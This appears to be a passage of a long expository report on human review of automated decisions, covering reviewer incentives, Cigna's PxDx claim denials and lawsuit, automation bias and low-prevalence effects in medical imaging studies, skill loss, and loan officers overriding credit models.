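Here *e* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *d* is the chance that someone later finds a missed error, *L* is the penalty the reviewer then suffers, and *k* is the effort a careful check takes. The condition overstates the reviewer's incentive to check because it assumes a careful check always finds the error. But many reviewers check even when the condition isn't met, because they care about the applicant or take pride in their work.

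Suppose that 3% of decisions are wrong, that someone later finds 5% of the errors a reviewer misses, and that the reviewer loses $500 in bonus for each one found. The expected penalty for skipping a check is then 75 cents. If the effort of a 12-minute check is worth $6 to the reviewer, the penalty per discovered error would have to exceed $4,000 to make checking worthwhile. That threshold would fall to $800 if the reviewer saw only a selected set of decisions, 15% of them wrong. It would rise to $12,000 if the machine improved until only 1% of its decisions were wrong, so a more accurate machine gives the reviewer less reason to check it.

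Quotas mainly increase *k*. Without a quota, a reviewer who spends ten extra minutes on a difficult file loses only the effort. With one, the reviewer has less time for other cases, and a supervisor can see the shortfall the same day. When reviewers are paid per case, the extra minutes also reduce their income. At $1 a case, a reviewer who spends 12 minutes checking one case earns $11 less than one who quickly approves 12 cases at a minute each.

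Neither arrangement changes *e* for a given file, though a quota that covers every decision keeps reviewers working through files that rarely contain errors. The effect on *d* is less direct. A manager who judges staff by finished cases can measure performance without reopening any of them, so errors may surface only when a customer complains. *L* can also shrink in practice if fast reviewers get good ratings regardless of their mistakes. An employer could deduct pay for missed errors, but if it did not also check overrides, reviewers could protect themselves by overriding too often.

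Social psychologist Spatola (2026) similarly argues in an opinion article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, that officials in public agencies with productivity targets come to accept the machine's output because questioning it seems to take more effort than it is worth.

Seeded errors raise the expected cost of skipping a check because the employer discovers every one the reviewer misses. If the lender planted them in 2% of cases and kept the $500 penalty, that cost would rise from 75 cents to nearly $11.

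### Cigna's bulk denials

Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records and interviews with former staff, that the American health insurer Cigna used software to select claims for denial and had doctors sign the denials.

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it is, Cigna pays; otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor the company employs to review claims. Former employees said that these doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

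That totals about 100 hours of doctors' time. Twelve minutes per claim would have taken 60,000 hours. The software had reduced the number of claims doctors had to review, as in the lender's third option, but Cigna did not use the time saved to review the remaining claims more carefully. A doctor who has not opened the file has little information beyond the codes the software has already compared, and so can hardly catch an error.

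The reported incentives also discouraged careful work. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had previously paid for the cheap ones. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases. In one document, the company estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so appeals were likely to reveal few errors.

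The records do not show how many of the denials were wrong. ProPublica followed one patient, Nick van Terheyden, whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. ProPublica also reported that a later letter to Cigna from the chair of a congressional committee cited figures showing that about 80% of appealed refusals to authorise treatment in advance were overturned. That rate is weak evidence of how many PxDx denials were wrong, since it comes from a different process and covers only contested cases.

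Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate and described PxDx as a way to speed up payments to doctors. In a fuller statement, Cigna says that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it pays 94% of these claims automatically, and that its denials make up less than 1% of all claims. Cigna says the review does not prevent anyone from receiving care because it takes place after treatment. It also says that doctors in its network should not bill patients for these denials, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

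These points limit the harm PxDx could do, but they do not answer the objection about time, because the 94% are claims that no doctor had to reject. According to Cigna's account in the Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, mismatched claims go to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time. One former Cigna doctor had told ProPublica that 50 claims took ten seconds.

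Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed. Cigna had argued that it kept its promise that a medical director would make decisions because doctors operated the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), since it would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only a physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The judge wrote that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

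The court had to take the patients' allegations as true at this stage, so it has not found that Cigna did what they describe. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that the court dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let the patients amend them. Three of the six patients also lost their other claims because Cigna's evidence indicated that PxDx had not handled their bills. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The August *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) mentions a parallel class action in Connecticut and a trial date of 30 November 2027 in California.

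Since 1 July 2026, an Arizona law (Arizona Legislature, 2025) has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent judgement. Nebraska has barred insurers from using AI output as the sole basis for such a denial, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Seven more states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, and RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts more than a dozen states with such rules. Oklahoma has considered a weaker version that would require human review but not necessarily independent judgement, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

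Arizona's wording would be the hardest for a system like PxDx to avoid. It forbids the director to rely solely on recommendations "from any other source", which covers a simple list as well as a neural network. If a law restricts "AI", an insurer could argue that matching codes doesn't count, and Cigna says its software uses neither AI nor algorithms.

None of the provisions that RISE Health describes sets a minimum time per case, but some require reports that could help regulators detect very short reviews. Washington requires annual reports on denials made with AI, and Maryland now requires quarterly reports of adverse decisions. A regulator that also knew how many hours the reviewing doctors worked could calculate the average time per denial.

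### Attention when errors are rare

A reviewer with enough time and good reason to check may still miss errors because they are rare. Psychologists have found that people may become less attentive during a long watch. They have also found that people tend to miss rare things even at the start.

Research on the first effect began with radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. In later experiments, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and had to report when it occasionally jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance also dropped after half an hour. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* emphasises that a medical image, unlike the clock hand's jump, stays on the screen until the reader moves on.

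This may be why Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did not find the same decline in breast screening. Readers' cancer detection did not fall measurably over 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Their time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds, and the share of women they recalled fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. For about half of the women, the two readers worked through the cases in opposite orders and both showed this pattern, so the order of the cases is unlikely to explain it. An earlier Norwegian study, however, found a small fall in detected cancers, about 5% over the first 100 cases. The English readers also chose their own pace and breaks, so their results may not apply to people working to a quota.

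The evidence for the second effect is stronger. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% of images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal queue of 14 radiologists at a working hospital, keeping cancer to about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the first reading, so those seven had been visible. The setting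 changed along with the frequency of cancer, but during the first reading the radiologists believed that real patients depended on them, which should have made them more careful.

The rarity of a target seems to affect people's willingness to say "yes" more than their ability to see it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe two changes that researchers have identified. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner, and they demand more evidence before they call something a target. They therefore miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. As a machine improves and its errors become rarer, a reviewer of its decisions would probably catch a smaller share of those errors and wrongly override a smaller share of its correct decisions.

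The figures do not transfer directly to loan files or complaints, because these experiments concern visual search. The effect may also depend on feedback. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, it appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. A loan officer rarely learns this, so may not develop the same reluctance to object.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that failed to remove the effect in the laboratory: making people wait before answering, recording them on video, and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. In the paper's first experiment, students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 displays with a known target and immediate feedback helped them find more of the real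 targets, with no significant rise in false alarms. Airports already do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train and monitor staff.

Later experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that the planted targets work by making targets seem more common, and that they mostly help people find targets similar to the planted ones. If a lender seeded its queue only with mistyped incomes, its reviewers would probably get better at spotting mistyped incomes but improve little at spotting other errors.

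## How seeing the machine's answer changes a reviewer's judgement

A reviewer usually sees the machine's answer before or while examining the case, and the answer can affect what they look for and what they conclude. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence, or to miss what it did not flag. A radiologist who orders a biopsy because the software marked a harmless cyst makes an error of commission. If she overlooks a tumour because the software left the image unmarked, she makes an error of omission. She can check a marked spot in seconds, but to find an unmarked tumour she has to search the whole image as carefully as if she had no software.

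### Following wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had prepared themselves but presented as coming from an AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a grade on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the supposed system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

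When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how these radiologists would have done alone. Some of the gap between 80% and 20% may be because the right suggestions helped them.

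The inexperienced readers corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions (the catch rate) and changed about 20% of the right ones for the worse (the false override rate). With 30% of the suggestions wrong, about 38% of their ratings would be wrong, more than if they had accepted every suggestion. For the very experienced readers, the figure would be about 29%, almost the same as for the system alone. Being one category off counts as an error here, so these figures overstate the number of mistakes that would matter to a patient.

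Experience seemed to protect readers better in Kim, Schramm and colleagues' *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with a commercial AI tool and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the tool had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm.

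Three of the readers were trainees with less than a year of experience in brain imaging. Without the tool, they rated the falsely marked spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in 7, and the number of follow-up MRI scans they recommended for these spots rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers, all certified neuroradiologists, gave the "certainly normal" rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the tool.

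The tool also helped the trainees, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Across all nine readers, the share of aneurysms found rose from 88% to 97%, and the mean reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared did not change. But the study tested only false alarms, so it cannot show whether the neuroradiologists would have noticed an aneurysm the tool had missed.

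### Missing what the machine did not flag

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested both kinds of error with a commercial AI tool. Ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool had not flagged and 14 false alarms it had raised.

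In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists look at 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, and decide whether each patient needed a CT scan. The radiologists did this in four sessions at least a month apart, first without AI and then three times with simulated AI results. These results marked four of the cancers as normal and eight of the healthy patients as abnormal. The analysis covers five radiologists, because a sixth had suspected the experiment's real purpose.

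The table shows how often readers were right about the cases the machine got wrong. The last row comes from an older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues cite. The experiment used computer-aided detection, the software that preceded today's AI, and compared two separate groups of readers.

| Images and type of machine error | Right without the machine | Right with the machine |
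|---|---|---|
| Mammograms where commercial AI missed a cancer | 71% | 39% |
| Mammograms where commercial AI raised a false alarm | 21% | 39% |
| Chest X-rays where simulated AI called a cancer normal | 97% | 67% |
| Chest X-rays where simulated AI called a healthy patient abnormal | 49% | 14% |
| Mammograms where older software missed a cancer | 46% | 21% |

In all three experiments, readers recognised fewer of the cancers the machine had missed when they saw its answer. The results for false alarms conflict. The simulated AI led radiologists to order more unnecessary scans, whereas the screening readers became better at dismissing the commercial tool's false alarms. With AI, the screening readers called more images normal both when the tool had missed a cancer and when it had raised a false alarm, so they may simply have become less willing to recall women. Eye tracking showed that they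 fixed their gaze slightly less often when they examined the unflagged cancers. All ten did the round without AI first, so practice with the images may also have affected the results.

Bernstein and colleagues also varied what the radiologists believed would happen to the AI result. In one session the researchers said they would delete it, and in another they said they would keep it in the patient's file. The radiologists wrongly ordered a scan for 80.5% of the false alarms when they expected the result to be deleted and 86% when they expected it to be kept. They also missed 33% of the unflagged cancers when the result would stay on file, compared with 27% when it would be deleted, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when the file would show a disagreement.

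With five readers and eight false alarms, a difference of 5.5 points is about two readings out of 40, which is weak evidence. But two radiologists in the aneurysm study gave a similar reason unprompted. They said they would feel obliged to follow up a spot the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch proposed reducing automation bias by making reviewers feel accountable for their own decisions. That could increase the bias if reviewers expect more blame for wrongly contradicting the machine than for wrongly agreeing with it.

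In one session of the X-ray experiment, the simulated AI also drew a box around the suspicious area whenever it called an image abnormal. The radiologists then missed 21% of the cancers the AI hadn't flagged, down from 33%, even though those images had no box. Bernstein and colleagues think the boxes may have saved the radiologists effort on the marked images, leaving more for the others. But this session always came last, after the radiologists had seen the same X-rays three times.

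### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who decides before seeing the machine's answer at least has an independent judgement to compare it with. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether deciding first helps people resist wrong advice. They expected it would, and Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had already found that techniques of this kind can reduce overreliance on AI.

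Forty-eight participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each sound. The others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but they had it give the right answer on only nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. The last ten sounds also came with pictures of the sound waves from different recordings, as a further sign that something was wrong.

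Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help. Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. On the last ten, participants who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time, and those who decided first were right 52% of the time. Half of the sounds were normal, so random guessing would have been about as accurate as the group that decided first.

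Those who decided first gave up many correct answers after seeing the AI's recommendation, although their initial answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks. The mismatched pictures are unlikely to explain this, because participants had already seen them when they gave their initial answers. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked about it directly.

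A simple calculation shows why forming an independent view may not be enough. Suppose that a physician is right 75% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, and the odds in favour of the AI are

(0.96 × 0.25) ÷ (0.04 × 0.75) = 8

On these assumptions, the AI would be right in eight disagreements out of nine, so the physician would be sensible to defer to it unless she had a particular reason not to. But if the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50%, she is right in three disagreements out of four. By deciding first, she can see that she and the AI disagree, but not that the AI has become unreliable. She could infer that from the growing number of disagreements, but only if she trusts her own answers enough to attribute the increase to the AI's errors.

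Participants seem to have blamed themselves, though Schlicker and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative. Those who decided first lost confidence in their initial answers sooner than they lost trust in the system, although those answers were no less accurate than before.

The trial weakens the case for relying on having reviewers decide first when they have heard that the machine is excellent, but it does not establish that deciding first makes their judgements worse. Each group had only 24 people, and the gap on the last ten sounds was little more than one sound per person. The AI also deteriorated much faster than a real system probably would, and participants had no patient to examine.

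On the first ten sounds, the AI was right 90% of the time, but participants who had its advice were right only 81% of the time. Human review therefore reduced accuracy even while the system was working well.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) also had participants commit to an answer first. The 94 radiographers and radiography students judged X-rays of arms and hands before and after seeing the output of a real but poor AI model, which was right on 12 of 21 examinations. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the model was wrong or when students judged images showing injury or disease. Nobody saw the AI's answer first, so the study cannot show whether committing to an answer reduced the influence of wrong output.

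### Explanations, warnings and labels

Neither explanations of the machine's suggestions nor videos about medical AI did much to stop radiologists from following wrong suggestions in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023). The 92 radiologists each graded 15 pairs of mammograms, and about 27% of the simulated suggestions were wrong. In the first study, some radiologists saw only the suggestion. Others could also open a heatmap of the areas that had supposedly led to it, or the heatmap and a list of the image's features. In the second, radiologists first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both, or watched nothing.

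One reason may be that an explanation of a wrong answer can also be wrong. A heatmap that highlights healthy tissue draws the radiologist's attention away from the tumour. A senior radiologist drew this study's heatmaps by hand, so the study tests whether plausible explanations help, not whether a particular technique for explaining AI works.

Longer training did not fully solve the problem either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language-model advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the damage.

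Researchers also disagree about whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine. Sánchez cites a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. On that evidence, part of what people call automation bias is ordinary deference to advice, and a second human opinion could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

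Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found that it did matter whether a mark was labelled as coming from an AI or from another teacher. They gave 1,339 teachers in Greece identical pieces of student work with a deliberately wrong mark and assigned the label at random. In an example described by Silicon Canals, four of five parts were ticked as correct, so the work was worth eight points, but the suggested mark was five. The teachers could see everything they needed to correct the mark.

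Teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they believed that an AI had given it. According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, the gap between the teacher's revised mark and the correct one was 22% larger under an AI label than under a human one. If teachers left an average error of one point under the human label, for example, they would leave 1.22 points under the AI label. The sample was much larger than in the medical experiments. Only the label can explain the difference, because the work and the mark were identical. But the teachers were marking an invented exercise, and no student's result depended on it.

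### When experts ignore good advice

In other experiments, experts made the opposite mistake and kept to their own view when the machine was right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read heart ultrasound scans from 200 patients, half of whom had a severely narrowed aortic valve. Without AI, the cardiologists misdiagnosed about 21% of the severe cases. The AI gave every severe case a high probability of being severe, but with its help the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly. Most of the remaining errors were in patients with a severe narrowing but a low pressure difference across the valve, a less typical form of the disease.

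Sánchez describes a similar result from a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. Physicians who could use GPT-4 on difficult written cases scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the physicians benefited so little. They may have rejected good suggestions or asked the model poor questions.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the accuracy of their own evidence. They also made less effort when the AI's confidence was high. This helps to reconcile the two sets of findings, since a reviewer may search a case less thoroughly because the AI's confidence is high and still overrate whatever they find. Such a reviewer would miss some of the AI's errors and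 wrongly overrule some of its correct answers.

A reviewer adds most when they know something the machine does not. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists AI predictions, additional information about the patient, or both. The predictions did not consistently improve diagnoses, but the additional information did.

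### How far the experiments apply to real reviews

Sánchez objects that the machine's error rates in these experiments are far higher than in clinical use. About 13% of its results were wrong in the chest X-ray study, 30% in Dratsch's test set and 47% in the screening readers' set. Researchers need many machine errors to measure how people respond to them, but the drop in accuracy on those cases is weak evidence of a tool's overall effect.

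When the AI had missed a cancer, the share that screening readers recognised fell by 32 percentage points. If a tool misses 10 of every 100 cancers, readers would therefore miss about three more of those 10, and could make up for this by finding about 3.6 percentage points more of the other 90. If it misses 30, they would need a gain of almost 14 points on the other 70. A good tool can therefore improve the overall result even if its readers do badly whenever it is wrong. This fits with a large trial in Sweden's live screening programme, where, as Sánchez notes, AI support increased cancer detection.

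High error rates could also make the experiments underestimate how readily people follow an individual mistake. Readers who see a wrong suggestion every few minutes have reason to become suspicious, whereas a real tool may be right for weeks. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of machine errors when those errors are rare, as the hospital experiment with added mammograms suggests.

A more serious objection to the largest effects is that they were measured with simulated tools. Dratsch and colleagues, for example, could choose wrong suggestions that a real system might never make. Studies of real tools have usually found more benefit. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians used a language model to classify deposits in neck arteries from written reports. Their most common error fell by 76%, from 88 cases to 21, while 4.1%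 of their 800 readings changed from right to wrong. Hall (2025) describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a commercial tool. With the tool, they were slightly better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, with no significant change in reading time. But real tools can also cause omissions. The screening readers were using one when they overlooked the unflagged cancers.

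The medical studies used small samples. The most experienced group in the aneurysm study had only three neuroradiologists, so their ratings could have stayed the same by chance. They were also working in their own speciality, which may explain the result better than their years of experience. In the heart-sound trial, by contrast, only about one participant in nine was a cardiologist.

Specialists may be better at rejecting an AI's false alarms than at catching what it misses. The neuroradiologists and the screening readers both handled false alarms well, but the screening readers, who were just as familiar with their task, missed far more of the cancers that the AI had not flagged. This is only a hypothesis, because the comparison rests on 13 people in two studies.

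Medical training does not seem to help much when the task is unfamiliar. In experiments by Viñas and colleagues, an AI system wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how well they would respond to a treatment. Physicians then treated the patients and saw results that contradicted the classification. Digital Health Insights reports that the physicians were no better at recognising the error than members of the public had been in an earlier study. In one experiment the treatment had no effect, and the physicians did not notice that either.

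None of these readings affected a real patient. A radiologist who expects to meet the family may check more carefully, but she may also have other scans waiting and less time than the experiment allowed. The results for images are also weak evidence about loan officers, who can sometimes check a score against a bank statement.

### Loss of unaided skill

To catch a machine's errors, reviewers must be able to judge cases without it. If they lose that ability through long use of the machine, they may catch a smaller share of its errors, even if the system, the rules and the time per case stay the same.

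The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool, comparing only examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The size of the drop is highly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

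The researchers did not assign doctors or patients to AI at random, so patients examined without AI after the tool arrived may have differed from those examined before, or detection may have fallen for seasonal or other reasons. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for measured differences between patients. But three months is too short to show that doctors permanently lost a skill. They may instead have concentrated less when the AI they were used to was off. Sánchez searched four databases and found no other study that directly measured how doctors performed without AI after using it routinely.

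The loss has to be weighed against the extra adenomas doctors find while the tool is on. In Repici and colleagues' randomised trial of a similar tool, which Sánchez also reviews, doctors detected adenomas in 54.8% of patients with the tool, compared with 40.4% without it. A hospital that always uses the AI might therefore still find more adenomas than before, but its doctors could become less able to spot the ones the AI misses.

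Skills can also decline for reasons unrelated to AI. *Chest auscultation*, an article about stethoscopes with built-in AI, notes that doctors were already getting worse at interpreting heart and lung sounds before these devices existed. It also suggests that doctors could improve by comparing their own interpretation with the machine's. Schlicker and colleagues found that having physicians decide first did not protect them from wrong advice, but they likewise think it might preserve skills, though it takes extra time. Their experiment used only 40 heart sounds, so it could not test whether skills were preserved.

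## Whether loan officers improve on credit algorithms

A loan officer has an advantage over the radiologists in those experiments because she can look for evidence that the software never had. She can phone an applicant about a new job, or, if the applicant is a bakery, ask a café whether it plans to buy its bread there. Researchers have also studied lenders making real loans. Their results suggest that officers improve on an algorithm when they have information about the borrower that it lacked. Officers tend to do worse when they review the same data or have their own reasons to approve a loan.

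### How new information should change a decision

Economists use the term soft information for facts that are hard to record in a database. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from officers' notes at a Chinese small-business lender. One borrower's son was willing to help repay the loan. Another borrower expected to settle a legal dispute within two months. An officer attributed a third borrower's rising debts to a house renovation that was now complete.

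A simple calculation shows when such a fact should change the decision. Suppose that a bank earns $10 on every $100 it lends to a borrower who repays, and loses $50 if the borrower defaults. If *p* is the chance of default, lending pays when

(1 − p) × 10 > p × 50

which means that *p* must be below one in six, or about 17%. The model gives the bakery a 20% chance of default. At that risk the bank would lose $2 per $100 on average, so the model refuses. The officer then learns about the supply contract. If 60% of similar businesses that repay have such a contract, but only 30% of those that default, the odds of repayment double from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1. The chance of default falls to 11%, and the bank can expect to earn about $3.30 per $100.

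If the officer instead asks for the bakery's accounts, which the model has already used, the odds should not change. If she approves the loan because the accounts impress her, she has counted the same evidence twice.

Officers can also change a decision for reasons unrelated to the chance of repayment. They may favour an applicant from their hometown, dislike lending to women, feel tired before a holiday or need one more approval to reach a target.

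### Why wrong refusals stay hidden

A bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. Suppose that a model refuses 1,000 applicants and an officer approves 100 of them. If 85 of those repay, the bank knows that the officer corrected 85 wrong refusals, but not how many of the other 900 applicants would have repaid. If 90 of them would have, the officer corrected 49% of the model's wrong refusals. If 540 would have, she corrected only 14%. The bank also cannot tell whether an officer was right to turn down someone the model had approved.

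Mistaken refusals matter most for the new legal rights to human review, since people mostly use these rights after being refused. Because these errors are hidden, they also distort the loan officer's incentives. A manager can trace a default to the officer who approved the loan, but can't see which rejected applicants would have repaid. An officer whose bonus depends only on defaults therefore protects it best by refusing loans.

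It is unclear which refusals should count as wrong. In the example above, 80 of every 100 applicants with a 20% risk would repay, yet the bank would lose money by lending to all of them. Refusing the whole group is the right policy for the bank but a mistake from the point of view of the 80. A moderator can reread a disputed post, but *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can check a credit prediction against the outcome when making the decision, because the borrower has not yet repaid or defaulted.

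A bank could find out more by lending to a random selection of the applicants it would normally refuse. With the figures above, 200 loans of $1,000 to people with a 20% risk would cost about $4,000 in expected losses. Lending to riskier applicants would cost more, and some of them would end up with debts they could not pay. Most researchers have had to work with the loans that lenders made.

### A machine instead of an underwriter

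*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares an automated system with human underwriters, the employees who decide whether to lend and on what terms, at one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. From 2013, the lender randomly assigned each application to the system or an underwriter, and neither could override the other. The lender assigned about 2 million applications this way, which led to about 140,000 loans.

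Human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the amount invested. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more (a relative increase of 10.2%) and were 1.6 points less likely to default (a relative decrease of 6.8%). About 41% of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers used the lender's earlier loans to estimate the rest of their profit. These estimates probably don't account for the profit gap, because it was 2.5 points among the nearly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed.

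The machine was fairly simple. Jansen and colleagues describe it as an equation from a regression, a standard statistical method that gives each risk factor a weight. The underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into a few risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On loans whose outcomes were harder to predict, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the machine's stayed fairly stable. Chen and colleagues cite a similar finding by Liu (2022) at a Chinese lender, where officers used fewer pieces of data than a machine-learning model and gave more weight to the most conspicuous ones.

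Incentives also played a part. Lenders bid against each other for car loans, and this one restricted high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters could offer a more competitive rate just below that limit. The borrowers they accepted there were riskier than those just above it, yet paid lower rates than the machine would have charged. After three years, the default rate just below the limit was 8 percentage points (38%) lower on the machine's loans than on the underwriters' loans.

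The experiment is good evidence against replacing such a formula with unaided underwriters. It is much weaker evidence about human review, because the underwriters never saw the formula's answer. A person who makes more errors than a formula can still improve on its results. Suppose a formula gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong and an officer working alone would get 150 wrong. If she sees the formula's answers and overrides 40 of them, 30 rightly and 10 wrongly, 80 errors remain.

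### Adding human judgement to the machine's

An economist writing for the World Economic Forum (2014) concluded that loan officers were worth having despite their biases, even alongside a model that used more than 700 pieces of data about each borrower. The question since then has been whether this remains true as models use more data.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 suppliers that sell to other businesses on credit. The suppliers used a platform that scored their customers and recommended a credit limit for each. The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the limit, and told them to use it to add their expertise and private information. The other suppliers saw only the recommendation. They could still lend more or less than the recommended amount, but the gap between recommended and actual credit grew by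 18% more among the suppliers with the slider.

On average, suppliers who had the slider ended up with customers who paid better and had better credit scores in the following months. But the improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For all other customers, the platform seems to have found most of what the suppliers knew.

When several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but also won more orders from these customers. The model predicted only whether a customer would pay late, so a supplier who accepted a slow payer in return for more sales may have had a sound reason to override it. Researchers who looked only at credit risk would count that decision as an error.

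In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had evaluators assess loan applications with an algorithm whose recommendation they could override. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and only some saw the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, but the size of the improvement depended on the combination of information and access to the algorithm's reasons.

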